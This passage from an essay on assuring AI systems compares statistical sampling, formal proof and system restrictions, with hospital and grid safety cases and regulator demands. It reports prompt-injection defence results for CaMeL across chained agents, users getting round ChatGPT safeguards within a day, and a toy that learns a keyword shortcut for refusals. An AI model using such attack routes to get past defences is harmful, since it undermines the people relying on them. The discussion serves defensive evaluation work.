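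CaMeL's protection depends heavily on its policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that attacks got through when the researchers turned the policies off. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agents completed far fewer tasks. A buyer who knows only that a product "uses CaMeL" therefore knows little about what it prevents.

Linking agents together creates another gap, because one agent's untrusted data can end up in the instructions it gives to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted data source can fail in this way even if CaMeL protects each agent. Their extension closed the gap by keeping instructions and untrusted data apart when agents communicate. In tests of 949 attacks on each of five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9 percent without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with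 CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the extension.

GPT-5.5 also withstood all 949 attacks without CaMeL, but an auditor should not treat the two results as equal. The researchers caution that stronger attacks might succeed against the unprotected model. For the extended system, they argue that no attack can use untrusted text to add a step to the plan, as long as the interpreter works correctly.

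### A wrong draft with a valid signature

A permitted action can still do harm. If the hospital's assistant gets 0.6 doses wrong in every 1,000 drafts, as the supplier's test suggested, then at 2,000 drafts a day it produces about 440 wrong drafts a year. If clinicians catch 90 percent of them, about 44 wrong orders go out with a valid signature. If the clinicians are tired and catch only half, about 220 do. The proof about the signature check holds in both cases.

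Careful review, at three minutes per draft, would take clinicians a combined 100 hours a day. If they spent ten seconds per draft, the total would fall to less than six hours, but they would probably miss much more.

The hospital can measure how well the review works by planting drafts that contain errors, after confirming that the pharmacy's software will block them. If clinicians sign 12 of 60 planted drafts, they catch about 80 percent, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 68 to 89 percent. Hard limits would catch some of the errors that clinicians miss. A maximum-dose limit stops a tenfold overdose of most drugs, but not a normal adult dose that is too high for a patient whose kidneys are failing.

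Limits on actions also cannot prevent omissions. If the assistant leaves a needed blood thinner out of a draft, the order breaks no limit and the clinician may sign it without noticing. Nikolaou and colleagues can check that a plan includes a required step, such as resolving an open security incident, but only if the user's request or a written policy contains the requirement. Nobody can list in advance every drug each patient will need, so the hospital has to find omissions by comparing a sample of drafts with what its pharmacists would have ordered.

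## Choosing and combining evidence

The hospital's proof about signatures does not cover wrong doses, and its sample of drafts cannot rule them out.

A trivial property makes this trade-off easier to see. Suppose the hospital wants every sentence from its assistant to begin with a capital letter. It could look for evidence in three ways:

- Staff check 2,995 randomly chosen replies. Finding no mistake would support a limit of one in 1,000.
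- A mathematician tries to prove the property for every possible prompt. As Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Benchmarks*, this is an NP-complete problem even for such a simple property.
- A programmer adds a few lines of code that capitalise each sentence before it reaches the screen. An auditor can check the code in minutes, and it works whatever the model writes. But it also changes "pH was normal" to "PH was normal".

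| | Statistical guarantee | Formal proof | System restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The whole task, for cases like those in the sample | One written property, for a defined set of inputs | Actions that pass through the control |
| Strength | Allows some failures | Allows none, if the specification and verifier are right | Allows none, while the settings stay the same |
| Cost | Ten times as many cases for a limit ten times stricter | Seconds to hours of computing for small networks; out of reach for large language models | Ordinary engineering work, plus the useful actions that the limit blocks |
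| After a model update | Needs a new sample | Needs a new proof | Usually still holds |
| Under deliberate attack | Does not apply, because attackers choose their cases | Holds for every input in the set | Holds unless the attacker finds another route |

If a harm can only happen through an identifiable action, such as a payment or a command to a pump, restricting that action is usually the best place to start. Proving a property of a neural network is worth the effort when the network is small and the property can be written as a formula. Other mistakes, such as a plausible but wrong dose or a missing drug, have to be assessed by sampling.

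Sampling takes more staff time when the model changes often. If the supplier updates the model every month and the hospital repeats its 150-hour test of drafts each time, the testing takes 1,800 hours a year, roughly the working hours of one full-time pharmacist. The hospital could negotiate for fewer updates, or accept a limit of one in 500, which would halve the work.

### A safety case for a grid operator

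Most systems need several kinds of evidence, and a safety case joins them into one argument. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system.

The writers of a safety case start with a top claim about the system in a stated use. They break it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to support directly with evidence. They also look for defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine the argument if justified. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend that outsiders join this search, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

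A hypothetical grid operator serves a region that uses up to 10,000 megawatts. Each afternoon, a neural network forecasts the next day's peak demand, and a conventional program schedules enough power stations to cover the forecast plus a reserve of 1,000 megawatts. The network has no connection to the stations. The operator's top claim is that over the next 12 months, forecasts that are too low will cause a power shortage on no more than one day in 1,000.

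| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The forecast is more than 1,000 megawatts too low on at most one day in 100 | No such error in 299 past weeks that the developers did not use for training | The test used the actual weather instead of the weather forecast available at the time, or a large data centre has opened since |
| 2. The schedule always covers the forecast plus 1,000 megawatts | A proof about the scheduling program | A power station's listed output is wrong |
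| 3. When demand exceeds the schedule, emergency supply fills the gap at least nine times in ten | 29 drills without a failure | All the drills took place in mild weather |
| 4. Nobody changes the network or the program without renewing the evidence | Update records and regular checks of the installed version | The supplier can install an update between checks |

The test for sub-claim 1 counts weeks because a cold spell can cause errors on several days in a row. If errors cluster this way, 299 days without an error count as only about 43 independent trials, which would support a limit of about 7 percent instead of 1 percent. The operator therefore needs 299 weeks of records, or nearly six years, and the oldest may come from a time when the region had far fewer heat pumps and electric cars.

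Sub-claim 4 gives the safety case an expiry condition. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends that a safety case record how the system can change during the period the claim covers. Here the operator would list planned retraining, new power stations and large new customers.

The top claim already allows for some shortages, but an assessor also has to decide how likely the claim is to be true. All four sub-claims have to hold. If the assessor is 95 percent sure of each, the doubts can add up, so confidence in the top claim could be as low as 80 percent. To ensure 95 percent confidence in the top claim, the assessor would have to be almost 99 percent sure of each sub-claim.

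Barrett and colleagues met the same difficulty in part of a safety case about cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, but each needed 99.3 percent confidence to give 95 percent overall. They expect such high confidence to be very hard to justify when it depends on judgements about the future. To make their own estimates reproducible, they used language models to simulate an expert panel, though reproducible estimates can still be wrong.

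### Evidence with a shared weakness

The grid operator gets its figure of one day in 1,000 by multiplying two other figures. The forecast is badly wrong on at most one day in 100, and emergency supply fails at most one time in ten. But multiplying them is valid only if emergency supply works as well on days with bad forecasts as it did in the drills.

Severe cold could make that assumption false. The forecast may be too low because the network's training data included no such days, and the emergency gas turbines may fail because their fuel supply freezes. If the turbines fail half the time on those days, shortages can occur on one day in 200, or nearly twice a year. The operator should therefore hold some drills in severe cold and use those results in the calculation.

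Two pieces of evidence for the same claim can both be flawed, even when one is meant to back up the other. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) gives the example of a system whose engineers have both tested and formally verified it. If someone finds a flaw in the tests, the verification still supports the claim. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, compare such arguments to a system that runs two versions of a program in case one fails. However, separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, and two pieces of evidence can likewise fail together.

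Suppose the operator checks its network with a back-test and a simulation, and each would pass an unsafe network 10 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would pass an unsafe network only 1 percent of the time. But suppose both use the same demand records, and there is an 8 percent chance that these records omit the conditions in which the network fails. Both checks then pass an unsafe network about 8 percent of the time. A third check on the same records would hardly improve that figure, so the operator would do better to find other records.

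A test and a proof can share a weakness even though their methods differ. For example, if both use a specification that ignores rooftop solar panels, their results may agree and still both be misleading on a cloudy day.

### Guarantees from a world model

Some researchers want a single quantitative guarantee for safety-critical AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers build one from three parts:

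- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. For a grid controller, it would cover power stations, lines and demand.
- The **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable, for example that no line ever carries more than its rated load.
- The **verifier** proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

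The world model would extend a proof from a network's outputs to their consequences, which the ACAS Xu proofs did not cover.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Improvised testing is level 1, and they want level 8 or higher for a strong guarantee. They point out that ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk about this approach, would make it illegal to have artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, and compares this to the rules for selling drugs.

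Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. This guaranteed the absence of certain bugs but not a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20 percent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

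Dickson also doubts that anyone can build an adequate world model when the harm depends on human biology. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect simulator, nobody could measure a patient's starting condition in enough detail.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated some of this. A world model can include its own uncertainty, and it can allow any human behaviour within a stated set without predicting exactly what people will do, much as the proof about the water tank allowed any inflow up to a maximum. They add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. In a comment published with Dickson's essay, a reader argues that Dickson often attacks a stronger claim than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. Proving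 that a DNA synthesiser never makes anything harmful might require simulating human bodies, but proving that it cannot make certain listed pathogens would not.

The narrow claims hold up against Dickson's objections, but some of the broader ones do not. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is an agent that diagnoses diseases, and its world model would have to include a model of the human body. Relying on a random sample of patients also means assuming that future patients will resemble past ones, but it does not require a model of how the body works.

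Including uncertainty also weakens a guarantee quickly. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>

Suppose a model of the grid has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong in any hour. A guarantee based on it holds with 97.6 percent probability for a day, but about 0.02 percent for a year. To guarantee 99 percent for a year, the operator would have to show that the model is wrong less than once in about 870,000 hours. By the rule of three, that would take about 300 years of observation without an error. Well-established physics can justify much of the missing confidence in how the model represents power lines, but not in how it predicts people's electricity use.

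Dickson expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with world models. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that ARIA, a British government research agency with a programme based on Dalrymple's ideas, dropped its plan to develop specialised AI for this work because general models had advanced faster than expected. But the programme's director, Ammann, acknowledges in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that even with better provers, people must still check the specifications and assumptions.

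Ammann also treats another of Dickson's objections as an open problem: a buyer needs good reason to believe a proof describes the system they actually have. An auditor can compare the program on a hospital's own computer with the verified version. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the hospital has to trust the supplier or find another way to check.

The ARIA programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely, and the programme has turned to verification tools, with cybersecurity as the first application. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in late 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections of critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. A firewall is a good target for proof because its designers can specify exactly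 which data may pass. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verified software of this kind but denies that it can replace work on the safety of general AI.

### The missing causal theory

Stanovsky and colleagues argue that regulators wrongly expect AI testing to work as it does for cars and drugs. A crash test at 50 kilometres an hour is informative about lower speeds because physics links speed to the force of the impact. A drug trial is informative about future patients because biology suggests which characteristics, such as body weight, affect the response. Regulators have no comparable theory of which features of a prompt will determine a language model's answer, so they do not know which prompts would be representative.

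Their example is a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests. The regulator tests it on six requests. It refuses the three dangerous ones and accepts the three safe ones, but all the dangerous requests happen to contain the word "help". A model that had only learned to refuse requests containing that word would pass, and might then comply when a child asked it to "provide instructions for building a bomb".

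This is a convincing argument against relying on a hand-written benchmark. But Stanovsky and colleagues go too far when they conclude that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour. Suppose testers draw 2,995 requests at random from children's real conversations with the toy, and the toy handles them all correctly. The zero-failure bound then holds whatever rule the model has learned, as long as later conversations come from the same population. Drug regulators also rely partly on observed results, and Stanovsky and colleagues accept that approved drugs can have side effects nobody can explain.

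A causal theory would give the regulator a reason to expect the same result with older children, in another language or when someone tries to misuse the toy. Without one, the developer needs new evidence for each of these settings. Perl, a co-author of *Beyond Benchmarks*, later proposed the statistical certificate with Levy. It supports a much weaker claim than a crash test does.

### Matching the evidence to the consequences

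Stanovsky and colleagues would require human approval for high-risk uses of deep learning. For low-risk uses, developers would have to define the possible failures and tell users that these failures cannot be fully prevented. Where human approval would be too hasty or too slow, a regulator could ask for a hard limit or an independent shutdown system instead.

The idea that greater danger calls for stricter evidence has wide support. Barrett and colleagues accept lower confidence, which takes less work to reach, for systems that can do less harm. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours lighter oversight of low-risk uses in banks (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman: Low-risk AI usage should get lighter regulatory touch*). State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, and their umbrella group has published risk tiers that examiners may use, along with questions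 to ask and documents to request (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

The error rate alone is a poor guide to the danger. Suppose a bank's assistant drafts 1,000 letters a day and gets 1 percent of them wrong. If each mistake costs $5 to correct, the bank loses $50 a day. If an agent makes 1,000 payments a day of $10,000 each and sends one in 1,000 to the wrong account, the bank could lose $10,000 a day, which is 200 times as much, even though the agent makes a tenth as many mistakes.

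A company has an incentive to describe its system as low-risk. An examiner can test that description by checking what the system is permitted to do, since permissions are easier to verify than intentions. The grid operator's forecasting network is fairly low-risk because it cannot control anything and the operator keeps a reserve. If the operator let a similar network control batteries and heat pumps directly, it would need much stronger evidence. *ARIA SAGEflex*, the website of an Oxford research project, says grid operators have not adopted one such kind of learned control because it lacks safety guarantees.

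### Reasonable demands in each sector

The second column of the table below lists evidence that a regulator or auditor could reasonably ask for as of December 2026. The last column gives an achievable alternative to each demand that nobody can yet meet.

| Sector | Reasonable demand | Demand that no one can now meet | Nearest demand that can be met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | A limit on the rate of wrong doses, from a random sample of the hospital's own orders, with a separate figure for children | Proof that an assistant never drafts a harmful order | Proof that no electronic order above a written dose limit reaches the pharmacy or a pump, plus a measured rate for other errors |
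| Healthcare | Tests showing that the assistant can open only the current patient's record | Proof from failed attacks that a model trained on patient records cannot reveal one | A reliable account showing that the supplier trained the model on no patient records |
| Banking | A back-test of the credit model in each risk band, against thresholds set beforehand | Proof that the model will stay accurate in the next recession | Regular monitoring, with lending limits that tighten automatically when errors pass a set level |
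| Banking | Limits on each payment and on the daily total, enforced outside the agent | Proof that no hidden instruction can mislead a language model | Proof that text from untrusted sources cannot determine who receives a payment or how much |
| Critical infrastructure | A shutdown system with its own sensors and a stated failure rate | Test results showing that a neural controller fails less than once in a billion hours | Evidence that the controller needs the shutdown system no more than once a year |
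| Critical infrastructure | A limit on large forecasting errors, with a separate figure for extreme weather | Proof that a forecasting error will never cause a blackout | Proof that the schedule always includes the agreed reserve, plus a limit on how often errors exceed it |
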